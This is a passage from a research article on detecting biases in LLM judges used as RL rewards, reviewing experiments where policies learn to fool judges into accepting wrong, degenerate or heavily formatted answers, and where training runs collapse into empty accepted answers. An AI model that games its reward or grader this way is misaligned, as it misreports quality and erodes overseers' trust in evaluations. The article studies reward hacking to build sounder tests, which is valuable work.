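| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.43 | +0.037 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.57 → 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.59 | +0.030 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.61 | +0.034 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
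| OLMo-2-1B judge | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.02 | −0.038 | 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Correct answers | 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.32 | +0.048 | – |
| Correct answers | 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.65 | +0.055 | – |

The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 combinations. To measure the control more precisely, Wang tested the control's final policies on 500 problems. Accuracy had risen by 0.054 for the larger policy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) and by 0.022 for the smaller one (95% interval −0.015 to 0.059).

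The recipe could therefore improve the larger policy, so that policy's flat accuracy under the judges can be attributed to the judges' rewards. We can't conclude the same about the smaller policy, because its accuracy didn't detectably improve even when Wang rewarded correct answers. This doesn't prove that the recipe was too weak for the smaller policy, since the interval for its gain includes a gain as large as the larger policy's.

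A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than a lack of improvement. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 with the OLMo judge but stayed at 0.32 under the gold reward. A training recipe's inability to raise quality can't explain that fall.

The evidence against the strongest judge is weak even for the larger policy. Accuracy at step 150 was 0.61 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.65 with the gold reward, a gap only slightly larger than the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 200 problems. Two runs may not differ significantly even when only one shows a significant gain, so researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between them.

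On open-ended tasks, where the gold measure is usually another judge, the policy may learn to exploit the gold measure too. A rise in the gold score then shows only that the recipe can raise that score. Human ratings of a sample of answers from the control run would help show whether quality also rose.

Wang's records also show why researchers should save the answers and measure progress in more than one way. The first gold measure required a row of hash signs before the final number. Some policies stopped writing the signs, so the measure marked correct answers as wrong, and Wang had to rescore the saved answers with a more lenient rule. When Wang measured progress in steps in the first eight runs, the judge alone seemed to determine how fast a policy learned to fool it. When Wang used KL divergence instead, the size of the policy also mattered.

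### Sampling sharpening

By contrast, accuracy on the answers that the policies wrote during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.74. The policies wrote these answers by sampling, which draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, rather than by greedy decoding.

Sampled accuracy can rise even when the policy's most likely answer stays the same, which Wang calls sharpening. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. If training raises its sampled accuracy on that problem to 90%, greedy decoding would typically have found the right answer even before training.

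To test for sharpening, Wang sampled four answers to each held-out problem after 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Sampled accuracy had risen by 0.13 for the smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger, while greedy accuracy had changed by 0.004 and 0.035, neither distinguishable from zero. Most of the sampled gain came from problems that greedy decoding already solved. The gold-reward runs showed the same pattern at step 50, so sharpening is not a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge.

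Sharpening is a real improvement for someone who will sample from the policy, because more of its answers will be right. The gold measure should therefore use the same decoding method as users. Sharpening can also change average length or formatting, because a policy that concentrates on its most likely answer stops producing the longer and shorter alternatives. Measuring these features under both greedy decoding and sampling would reveal this effect.

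### Longer answers without evidence of a length bias

In 10 of the 11 combinations for which Wang reports length, the answers written during training grew from about 100 tokens to between 135 and 191. Longer answers, more approval from the judge and flat or falling accuracy together usually suggest a length bias.

But length does not explain why the judges accepted wrong answers. In those 11 combinations, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, they were 124 tokens long, compared with 146. In the twelfth combination, the lengths were about the same (186 compared with 183). Wang and an LLM agent also read 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the gold measure had marked wrong. Most were just fluent, confident solutions with a mistake in them. The first error was a wrong plan in 127 of the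 answers and an arithmetic slip in 54.

The study therefore found judges that accept wrong answers, but no evidence that they reward length. The comparison doesn't exclude a length bias, because harder problems may need longer solutions and make the judge more likely to reject a solution. Giving the judge padded and unpadded versions of the same solution would be a better check. To find out whether the judge's reward caused solutions to grow longer, researchers would compare that growth with the growth under the gold reward.

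### Rewarding only the feature

Training with a reward based only on the suspected feature tests whether that feature alone raises the gold score. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward, for example, raised simulated win rates almost as much as ordinary PPO did. In an optimization test, researchers would train a policy with such a reward until its answers were as long as those of the judge-trained policy, then compare the two policies' gold scores. If length alone raises the gold score, either longer answers really are better or the gold measure shares the suspected bias, and researchers need a different measure to find out which.

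*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a Qwen3-4B policy that learned to exploit GPT-4o as a judge, even though the judge could see the reference answer. On held-out factual questions, the judge marked 31.3% of the trained policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. For the starting model, the judge marked 5.3% correct, and 8.0% contained the reference answer. On a second set of questions, 59% of the trained policy's answers had markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context".

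Su then asked GPT-4o to add structure to the starting model's answers without changing their content. The share that the judge marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su attributes the increase to formatting, but GPT-4o may have known some of the answers and corrected them while rewriting. With GPT-5 as the rewriter, the share rose to 20.0%, which fits either explanation. Counting how many rewritten answers contain the reference answer would help distinguish the two, and adding the headers with a script would rule out such corrections.

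### Planting a known bias

When neither length nor the gold score changes, the judge may be unbiased, or the test may be too weak to detect its bias. Researchers can tell which by adding a known bias to the reward and checking whether the test detects it. Wang and colleagues did this with four biases, including one toward self-praise, on each of two prompt sets, one for instruction following and one for health questions. Each favored feature earned a half-point bonus.

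The table gives the step at which exploitation was judged to have begun. The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers. After training without a planted bias, the model scored 33.3 on the instruction-following benchmark and 47.4 on the health benchmark.

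| Planted preference | Prompts | Exploited from step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Warm closing phrases | Instructions | Never | – | – |
| Warm closing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
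| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Three-part format | Health | Never | – | – |

In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited a bias known to be present. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those domains for the policy to discover them in time. Policies found a bias sooner when the feature often accompanied success, probably because training reinforced the two together. A run of 100 steps would have exposed only two of the six biases the policies eventually exploited.

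The policy also took longer to start exploiting smaller biases. When particular words in health answers earned a bonus of 1 point, exploitation began at step 70, compared with step 91 for 0.5 points and step 133 for 0.3 points. Researchers can therefore plant progressively smaller biases to find the weakest one their test detects within its budget. Once the policy had found the three-part format, a larger bonus did not make it adopt the format faster. Qwen3-4B managed that format only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

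The planted bias should resemble the suspected one, because different errors can have very different effects. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in a program that checked arithmetic answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run, while rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A test that detects a blatant preference for one word may therefore miss a mild preference for length. Gupta and Joshi also warn that several central results in this field, including those of Wang and colleagues, rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

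### Changing the judge or its prompt

Another control keeps the policy and training recipe fixed but changes the judge. If answers grow longer with one judge but not another, the algorithm alone cannot explain the growth. If they grow longer with both, the judges may share a bias, or the algorithm may be responsible.

Wang trained the smaller policy against judges of similar size from three families. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 0.16 to 0.47 with Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.28 to 0.76 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.27 to 0.89 with OLMo-2-7B. Since the policy and algorithm were the same each time, these differences must come mostly from the judges.

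The answers' format also depended on the judge. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, the larger policy replaced the row of hash signs with "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama models' answers. All eight runs with the Qwen judge of the same size kept the hash signs. This is only weak evidence that a policy picks up the style of its judge's model family, because some runs with other Qwen judges also dropped the signs.

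A replacement judge can share the original judge's errors, as Zhou found. In Wang's study, answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, but answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly fooled it too.

Changing the judge's prompt can show whether the instructions cause the problem. Su replaced a long grading prompt with a five-line one and saw no more exploitation in many later runs. However, the new setup also used a lower sampling temperature, and the later runs used other models and data. The original exploit had appeared in only 1 of 16 runs. If the new prompt made no difference and each run had a 1 in 16 chance of producing the exploit, 16 new runs would all avoid it 36% of the time. It would take about 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

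### Random rewards

Random rewards contain no information about quality or length, so any consistent change they cause comes from the training procedure and the starting policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

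Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise the Qwen model's score. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the limit on each update may, as a side effect, reinforce habits the model already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with random rewards and this limit mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probabilities, which resembles sharpening. Either way, the gold score must rise more under a judge than under random rewards before the rise counts as evidence that the judge recognizes quality.

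The control must use the same starting policy and many seeds, because the effect of random rewards can vary with both. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and never ended above 9.5%.

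To check whether the judge is causing answers to get longer, researchers can shuffle its scores among the answers to each prompt, just as they can shuffle the labels for DPO. But this may not reveal length growth caused by GRPO's division by length, because with random scores the division's effects on rewards and penalties should roughly cancel. The gold-reward control is a better check for that growth.

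### Seeds and equivalence margins

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. If half of all runs collapse, a researcher who does two runs has a 25% chance of seeing no collapse.

Scoring the same answers repeatedly doesn't measure variation between training runs. When Su had GPT-4o grade one policy's answers five times, the standard deviation was at most one percentage point, but all five gradings came from the same training run. Wang's intervals for the gold-reward control account for the choice of problems but not the choice of seeds. The smaller policy's two runs changed by −0.008 and +0.052.

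A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large, because the lack of significance only means that the confidence interval includes zero. To claim that there was no gain, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest gain that would matter, and show that the upper end of the interval is below it. To claim that two results are equivalent, they have to show that the whole interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive values of the margin.

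Wang ran an equivalence test on how much the smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen judges. The difference was 0.018, on a scale where 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. Its interval, from −0.106 to 0.143, was just inside the chosen margin of ±0.15. Wang did not run an equivalence test for accuracy and accepts that small gains are possible. After 50 steps with the Qwen judge, the interval for the larger policy's gain in greedy accuracy reached 0.094, well above the 0.054 it eventually gained under the gold reward.

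A natural margin would be, for example, half the gold-reward control's gain, which is 0.027 for the larger policy. With 500 problems and two seeds, Wang's interval extended about 0.04 on either side of the estimate, so even a measured gain of zero would not rule out a real gain above the margin. About 1,200 problems would narrow the interval enough, and more seeds would be needed to account for variation between runs.

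### Best-of-n or training

Most of these controls take much less compute with best-of-n sampling. One of Wang's runs generates 64 answers per step, or 12,800 answers over 200 steps. For the same number of answers and verdicts, researchers could sample 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. From each set of 64, they could then pick the answer that the judge or the gold measure scores highest, the longest answer, or a random one. Testing a new judge would only require scoring the existing answers. Best-of-n sampling also has no training algorithm that could lengthen the answers.

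The disadvantage of best-of-n is that it stays close to the starting policy. Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats. In Wang's study, the smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats by the time it was clearly fooling the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the larger policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats by the time it was clearly fooling the 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n would need an n of about 400 to move 5 nats and about 2 million to move 13.5. But best-of-n might fool the judge at a lower KL divergence, since reinforcement learning usually produces more divergence for the same amount of optimization.

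Whether best-of-n sampling finds a judge's errors depends on how common they are. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training began, so best-of-n would find many of these errors. The formatting exploit appeared in Su's policy only after about 400 steps, and 64 samples from the starting policy might not have included anything like it.

The compute needed for training varies widely. With four seeds, each new pairing of the smaller policy and a judge took Wang 2.5 to 4.4 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on the faster H100 for a policy with 4 billion parameters and judges with 27 billion. Best-of-n is a sensible first test, and training is worth adding if the judge will later serve as a reward.

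### Reading the outcomes

The table below applies to runs in which the judge's score rose. A feature is "up" if it grew more than it did in the gold-reward control at the same KL divergence. A gold score is "flat" if its change is within the equivalence margin. The control column shows whether rewarding the gold measure raised the gold score.

| Feature | Gold score | Control | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
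| Up | Up | Up | The judge rewards some quality if the gain exceeds that under random rewards. If the gain is smaller than the control's, the judge may still overvalue the feature. |
| Up | Flat | Up | The judge gave credit that the answers had not earned. A bias toward the feature is likely if the judge also prefers it in pairs that differ in nothing else. |
| Up | Down | Up | The judge rewards worse answers. The same paired comparison is needed to blame the feature. |
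| Up | Up | Flat | The control may need more seeds or steps, or the judge's scores may be easier to learn from than the gold measure. |
| Up | Flat | Flat | The judge gave unearned credit, but the policy may have had nothing better to learn, so even a slight preference could explain the growth. |
| Up | Down | Flat | The judge rewards worse answers, unless random rewards cause a similar fall. |
| Flat | Up | Up or flat | There is no sign of a bias toward this feature. |
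| Flat | Flat | Up | The judge made some other error, which reading the answers may reveal. |
| Flat | Down | Up or flat | The judge probably rewards some other fault, unless random rewards cause a similar fall. |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | The judge gave unearned credit for something else, and the run says little about this feature. |

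## What it means when training exposes no bias

If training against a judge leaves length, formatting and style unchanged, the judge may have no bias toward them, or the policy may never have written answers that triggered the bias. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy sometimes writes. A judge might give full marks to any sonnet, but training won't expose this if the policy never writes one. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why, in two of their eight settings, the policy never exploited the planted bias.

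### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit. They studied 14 patterns of degenerate answers, which make no real attempt at the problem but which some judges accept as correct. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers it can expect per training step when training begins:

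exposure = N · p · a

Here N is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and a is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge always accepts a pattern but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 answers, the pattern's exposure is 0.026. If the judge accepts another pattern only half the time but the policy writes it in 2% of answers, that pattern's exposure is 2.56, a hundred times higher.

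The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems, and the judges compared each answer with a reference answer. Of 174,760 answers, only 19 followed any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted every such answer would have rewarded fewer than nine of them in a 300-step run.

Lyu and colleagues therefore made the patterns more common. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with degenerate ones, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three mixtures so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often the judges accepted it. Before reinforcement learning, they estimated *p* from 4,000 of the fine-tuned policy's answers and *a* from each judge's verdicts on 471 problems.

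The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that followed it and that the judge accepted had risen, as a share of all evaluation answers, by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2.

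A static probe of the judge would therefore have picked the wrong pattern in half of these runs. It is better at identifying which patterns a policy exploits at all. The judge's acceptance rate was higher for a randomly chosen exploited pattern than for a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Lyu and colleagues also did six runs, each from a different starting policy. They added only two patterns in each run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that one had higher exposure and the other had either higher acceptance or higher frequency. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure, matching the predictions they had recorded before training. The table shows three of these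 runs, with the patterns labeled by letter.

| Judge | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | A | 2.16% | 61% | 3.37 | 50 |
| | B | 0.39% | 90% | 0.89 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | B | 1.59% | 90% | 3.66 | 50 |
| | C | 2.02% | 30% | 1.55 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | D | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | 40 |
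| | E | 0.56% | 86% | 1.24 | 170 |

Three of the 36 main runs used a policy that had never seen degenerate answers in fine-tuning. These runs used hard problems and the most easily fooled of the seven judges, but the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. In the three matching runs with degenerate answers in the fine-tuning data, the policy exploited the judge every time. The judge, prompts and algorithm were the same in all six runs, so the lack of exploitation in the first three was not evidence that the judge was sound.

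More training might have changed the result. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. By that formula, the original policy, whose exposure was below 0.03, would have needed about 10,000 steps to begin exploitation, even with a judge that accepted every degenerate answer. The formula was fitted to patterns with exposures of about 2 or more, so this is only a rough estimate of how far 300 steps fell short.

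### Hard and easy prompts

For each of 12 combinations of judge and starting policy, Lyu and colleagues trained the policy once on hard problems and once on easy ones. The original policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern only on the hard problems. In the other five, it exploited no pattern on either set.

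The difference probably comes from how GRPO computes its training signal. Suppose that the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so an accepted answer gets this signal, called its advantage:

advantage = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer's advantage is about 0.5. Early in training, the judges that policies could fool accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A degenerate answer that fooled the judge therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem. The judges accepted 14.7% of degenerate answers on both the hard and easy sets, so they were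 no more lenient on hard problems.

Degenerate answers that the judge rejects get a negative advantage, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. With q₀ as the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers, the expected advantage per degenerate answer is proportional to

(a − q₀) / √( q₀(1 − q₀) )

For a pattern that the judge accepts half the time, this quantity is +0.71 on hard problems (q₀ = 0.21) and −0.29 on easy ones (q₀ = 0.64). Training therefore makes the pattern more common on hard problems and less common on easy ones. However, the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and no run used hard and easy problems from a single source.

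This result may not apply to judges that give graded scores. If all the answers to an easy question are equally good, GRPO amplifies even a slight preference for length, so training on easy questions could reveal a length bias better than training on hard ones. No experiment has compared the two cases, but in both, the choice of prompts can determine whether a bias shows up.

### Later takeovers

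Exposure predicts only which pattern a policy exploits first. In the table's first run, the policy began to exploit pattern A at step 50 and pattern B at step 70, and by step 300 B had replaced A. The judge initially accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns did better than average, and A earned more rewards because the policy wrote it more often. Once A filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached A's own 61%, leaving A almost no advantage. The judge accepted B 90% of the time, so B kept gaining.

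A takeover also requires the policy to keep writing the second pattern. In another run with A and B, the policy had stopped writing B, and A remained dominant. Across all their experiments, Lyu and colleagues found six runs in which the policy later exploited another pattern. In all six, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive similar behavior from a simplified model of training. When answers share no features, an answer's logit (the number that sets its probability) grows at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. The logit of a common answer with a mediocre score can therefore grow faster than that of a rare answer with the highest score. They prove that the policy can then stay near the mediocre answer arbitrarily long.

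The order in which features rise during training therefore does not rank the biases by size. In the table's first two runs, the same judge accepted pattern B 90% of the time, but the policy exploited B second in one run and first in the other. If length rises at step 50 and bold text at step 200, the judge may still overvalue bold text more than length.

A feature may also fail to rise because the policy exploited another one first. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, and this began only 10 steps later than the original exploit had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

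### What a null result covers

If no suspected feature rises during training, that null result holds only for the combination of judge, starting policy, prompts and training budget used. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with several judges. With one judge, the reward did not diverge from GPT-4o's verdicts until about iteration 450, so a run of 400 iterations would have missed the divergence. That judge was fine-tuned from another model, which the policy never exploited, even though that model accepted between 5% and 26% of degenerate answers of six kinds in a static probe. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to exploit it.

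Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own starting policies. On hard problems, these policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. Huang and colleagues' null result for the original judge therefore did not hold for every policy.

The details of training also affect how soon a policy learns to exploit a loophole. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which a policy could pass programming tasks by exploiting a loophole in the tests, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited it. Policies that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach this step sooner. The step also varied with the random seed, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt.

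The order of the tasks also greatly affected when exploitation began. Deng and colleagues designed task orders to delay exploitation and selected four with a simulator. With the same tasks, these orders delayed exploitation by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. A training budget long enough to expose a loophole under one order could be far too short under another.

These findings suggest that a null result is stronger evidence against some biases than others. Length varies among the answers to almost any prompt, so nearly every group of eight gives the policy some evidence of whether the judge prefers longer ones. The style of another model family may be much rarer. If a Qwen policy writes like a Gemma model once in 1,000 answers, a run with 256 answers per step will produce about one such answer every four steps. If neither length nor Gemma-like style increases during a run,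 the run is therefore better evidence against a length bias than against a bias toward Gemma's style. This is an inference, since Lyu and colleagues studied degenerate answers and accept-or-reject verdicts, not style. It also applies only to ordinary variation in length, because a policy may rarely write answers several times longer than usual.

Researchers can check for this problem by counting how often the starting policy shows each feature. When a pattern never appeared in 4,000 samples, Lyu and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that its exposure was at most 0.19. In their main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. If a suspected feature is that rare, researchers could fine-tune the policy to make it more common, as Lyu and colleagues did, and repeat the test.

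### Reward variance

Training can also fail to reveal a bias because the judge gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. Reward variance is the variance of the scores for a policy's answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the starting policy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The same bound applies to the time needed to raise true quality.

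The drift formula leads to a similar conclusion about length, because the covariance of length and score can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 7, training against it can't change average length much at a given β, even if length explains all the remaining variation in its scores.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of variance by treating one reward model as the true reward and making a copy that ranked all answers identically but gave them scores that were closer together. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against the copy and against less accurate reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's answers correctly. The true reward rose more slowly with the copy than with the less accurate models.

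The variance in scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A judge may separate one policy's answers clearly and give another's nearly identical scores, so a null result with the second policy is weak evidence about the first. Researchers can measure the variance before training by scoring several answers to each prompt. GRPO should reduce the problem because it enlarges small differences in score, but if the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the group provides no training signal.

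### Whether an undiscovered bias matters

If no realistic policy ever finds a bias, the bias may be harmless in training. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this claim. Suppose that the judge's scores are correct except on a set Z of answers. A policy that trains on these scores for a time T will then stay close to one that trains on the true reward, provided that

π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / ( Δ · exp(10B²T) )

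The left side is the probability that the starting policy writes an answer in Z. On the right, Δ is the judge's largest error on Z, and B is the length of the longest feature vector the model uses to represent an answer. "Close" means that the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most ε.

Some of the judge's errors do little harm even when the answers it misscores are common. If the starting policy's answers average 6 points and the judge gives a padded answer 4 points instead of the 2 it deserves, training will generally still make that answer less likely.

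However, the guarantee for rare answers weakens quickly as training continues. With B = 1, each additional unit of training time reduces the permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000. The proof also assumes a much simpler policy than a language model, with a single prompt and exact gradients. It explains why a rare error can stay harmless for a while, but it can't show that a particular judge is safe for a long training run.

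A developer who will use the judge only with the tested policy, prompts and budget can reasonably give low priority to a bias that training did not expose. But the same judge may also rank other models. If it overvalues Gemma's style, it will rank Gemma models too high, even if a Qwen policy never learns to write that way.

The developer may also use the judge to train a different policy later. In four of Lyu and colleagues' six runs with two patterns, 60 degenerate answers among 2,000 fine-tuning examples were enough for the policy to exploit the judge within 60 steps. Fine-tuning a policy entirely on another model's answers would probably make that model's style far more common than those patterns were, so a bias that never appeared in the first policy's training could affect the new policy's training from the start.

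## Removing the suspected bias and training again

Researchers can also subtract the suspected feature from the reward, train the same starting policy again, and compare the gold scores of the two trained policies. If the judge's preference for length was pure bias, the second policy's gold score should be the same or higher. If it is lower, the extra length may have been useful.

This prediction assumes that both policies move equally far from the starting policy. In the earlier worked example, the judge scores q + 0.3L, so subtracting 0.3L leaves a perfect judge. Yet with β still at 0.5, average quality rises by only 0.08, compared with 0.14 before the correction, because the subtraction also narrows the spread of the scores and the policy moves 0.08 nats instead of 0.38. At 0.38 nats, the corrected judge would raise quality by 0.174. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected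 scores to their original spread, which would produce the same 0.174 rise here.

Singhal and colleagues, whose attempts to shorten answers had mixed results, did not measure whether the policies had started to exploit something else.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four seeds for each penalty. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

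They then gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which requires short factual answers in the policy's own words. On TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the key. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

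| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
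| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

The larger penalty shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but considerably hurt performance on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the damage. The smaller penalty moved most measures in the same direction, but with four seeds the changes were at or near the limit of what the experiment could detect. The researchers also tested for sycophancy by questioning the policies' answers, and found no significant change in the share of correct answers that the policies then abandoned.

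The larger penalty was probably bigger than any length bias it was meant to remove. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit left little room for more. In a separate experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the same reward model's scores had an average correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same prompt. With the larger penalty, answers were shorter than before training, so the policy was probably being rewarded for brevity. The penalty experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can do harm, but not that a penalty that exactly offset the bias would.

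### Lost value or a second bias

Accuracy may have fallen because the extra length was useful. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes reasoning models perform worse. That reward comes from an answer key, so the models have no biased judge whose other preferences they could exploit. The paper attributes the problem partly to a mismatch between the penalty and question difficulty. Under GRPO, for example, if every answer to an easy problem is correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty, so even a small penalty has its full effect.

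This explanation doesn't fit the TriviaQA result well. A correct answer there takes only a few words, so a policy should not lose accuracy just by leaving out detail. Weng and colleagues' length-controlled runs also kept nearly all of the usual gain, even though they saved more tokens than the larger penalty here, which reduced length by 17%. The penalty may still have damaged the policy's free-form answers in some other way. MMLU would not reveal this, because its answers are single letters.

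Lamparth and colleagues favor a second explanation, in which the policy switched from earning reward with longer answers to earning it with more confident ones. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. Dropping qualifications could therefore reduce the policy's length penalty and also raise its score.

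To see how this happens in the worked example, suppose the judge's score is q + 0.3L + 0.3T, where T is how confident an answer sounds. As before, T has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with quality, but its correlation with length is now −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The correction removes the 0.3L term.

| Judge's score | Change in quality | Change in length | Change in confidence |
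|---|---|---|---|
| q + 0.3L + 0.3T, β = 0.5 | +0.140 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| q + 0.3T, same β | +0.080 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| q + 0.3T, same KL divergence | +0.097 | −0.12 | +0.73 |

The judge gives confidence the same weight before and after the correction. Longer answers hedge more, so the reward for length had limited how confident the answers became. Without that reward, confidence rises at least twice as much. The gain in quality shrinks by almost a third, even at equal KL divergence, although two answers that differ only in length are equally good. A lower gold score after a correction therefore does not prove that length was valuable.

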